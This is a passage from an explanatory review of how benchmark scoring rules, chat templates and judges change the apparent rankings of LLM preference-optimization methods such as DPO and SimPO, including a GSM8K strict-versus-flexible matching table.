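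Percentages can also make a gain look larger than it is, because a relative gain depends heavily on the baseline. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Hybrid-DPO, which ignores the reference policy on pairs where that policy favors the rejected response, so that training keeps correcting those pairs for longer. The paper reports a 41.2% average relative improvement over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. A 7.5-point gain would be a 41% improvement over the DPO score of 18.2 that Meng and colleagues reported on AlpacaEval 2, but only 28% over Gorbatovski and colleagues' 26.8.

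### Exact answers and answer formats

Every GSM8K problem has a correct number as its answer, but a program has to find the model's answer in its response. Strict matching accepts only an answer in the prescribed format, while flexible matching looks for a number anywhere in the text. In a 2026 comparison of 20 DPO variants, Li (not the Li of the Arena-Hard paper) reports both scores for Qwen 2.5.

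| Model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

At 3 billion parameters, whether training helped depends on the scoring rule. SFT and DPO raised the strict score by 6 or 7 points and lowered the flexible score by about 20. The evaluation prompt may have contributed to the low strict scores. At 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Li's prompts included eight worked examples, which show a model the expected format, but Li does not report how many were used at 3 billion.

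Formatting also inflates the apparent benefit of a larger model. From 3 to 7 billion parameters, DPO's accuracy rises by 67 points under strict matching but by 42 under flexible matching, which is more lenient. Flexible matching therefore removes more than a third of the gain that Li attributes to scale.

SimPO's rank at 7 billion parameters also depends on the matching rule. It is first of the five methods with strict matching but fourth with flexible matching, 4 points behind DPO. Li takes SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting, but both rules should accept a response that gives the right answer in the right format and then stops. In at least about 5% of problems, the strict rule found the correct number and the flexible rule did not, perhaps because the model wrote other numbers after its answer.

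Chat templates can have a similar effect. Feuer and colleagues tested one Mistral 7B model on LiveBench, a set of questions with known answers. The model averaged 14.1 with one template and 3.8 with another, a larger difference than most of those between preference losses.

### Why the spread shrank on other tests

On GSM8K, the methods Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored from 38.7% for SimPO to 58.0% for a version of GRPO, a spread of 19.3 points. On MATH, five methods including these two were within 0.54 points of each other. On three tests of general reasoning, the methods' averages differed by at most 0.47 points. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training, especially when the answer's format counts.

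Another explanation is that training barely changed scores on the other tests. The model averaged 59.3% on general reasoning before training, and every version scored between 59.0% and 59.5% afterwards. A test cannot rank methods if none of them changes the score. If five equally good models were each tested on a separate set of 5,000 MATH problems, sampling error alone would make the highest and lowest scores differ by about 1.5 points on average. The observed spread is smaller, probably because the models answered the same problems and still gave many of the same answers.

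Li trained briefly, at a low learning rate, and only on school mathematics, so the results do not show that algorithms are interchangeable outside their training task. Lanchantin and colleagues saw accuracy on MATH-500 fall by 12 points after online DPO training on general requests, so preference training can have large effects on other tasks.

### Disagreements that a change of judge or metric can explain

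The ranking of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO after equal tuning is the result that a different judge or benchmark could most easily overturn, because the gaps are small and models trained with these methods write answers of different lengths. The same is true of DPO's small lead over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' summarization test.

The judge probably doesn't explain why SimPO's lead over DPO was smaller in Gorbatovski and colleagues' study than in Meng and colleagues'. Both studies used AlpacaEval 2 with length control, and most of the change came from DPO scoring higher in Gorbatovski and colleagues' study. ASFT also improved greatly on summarization when only $\beta$ changed and the judge stayed the same.

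In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, GPT-4, human raters and a separate reward model all rated PPO above DPO, so the result probably did not depend on any one of them. For programming, the researchers used test cases instead of a judge to check whether each program worked.

The scoring rule does not explain SimPO's poor result at 1.5 billion parameters either. In the runs for which Li gives both scores, SimPO trailed DPO by 7.7 points with strict matching and 6.8 points with flexible matching.
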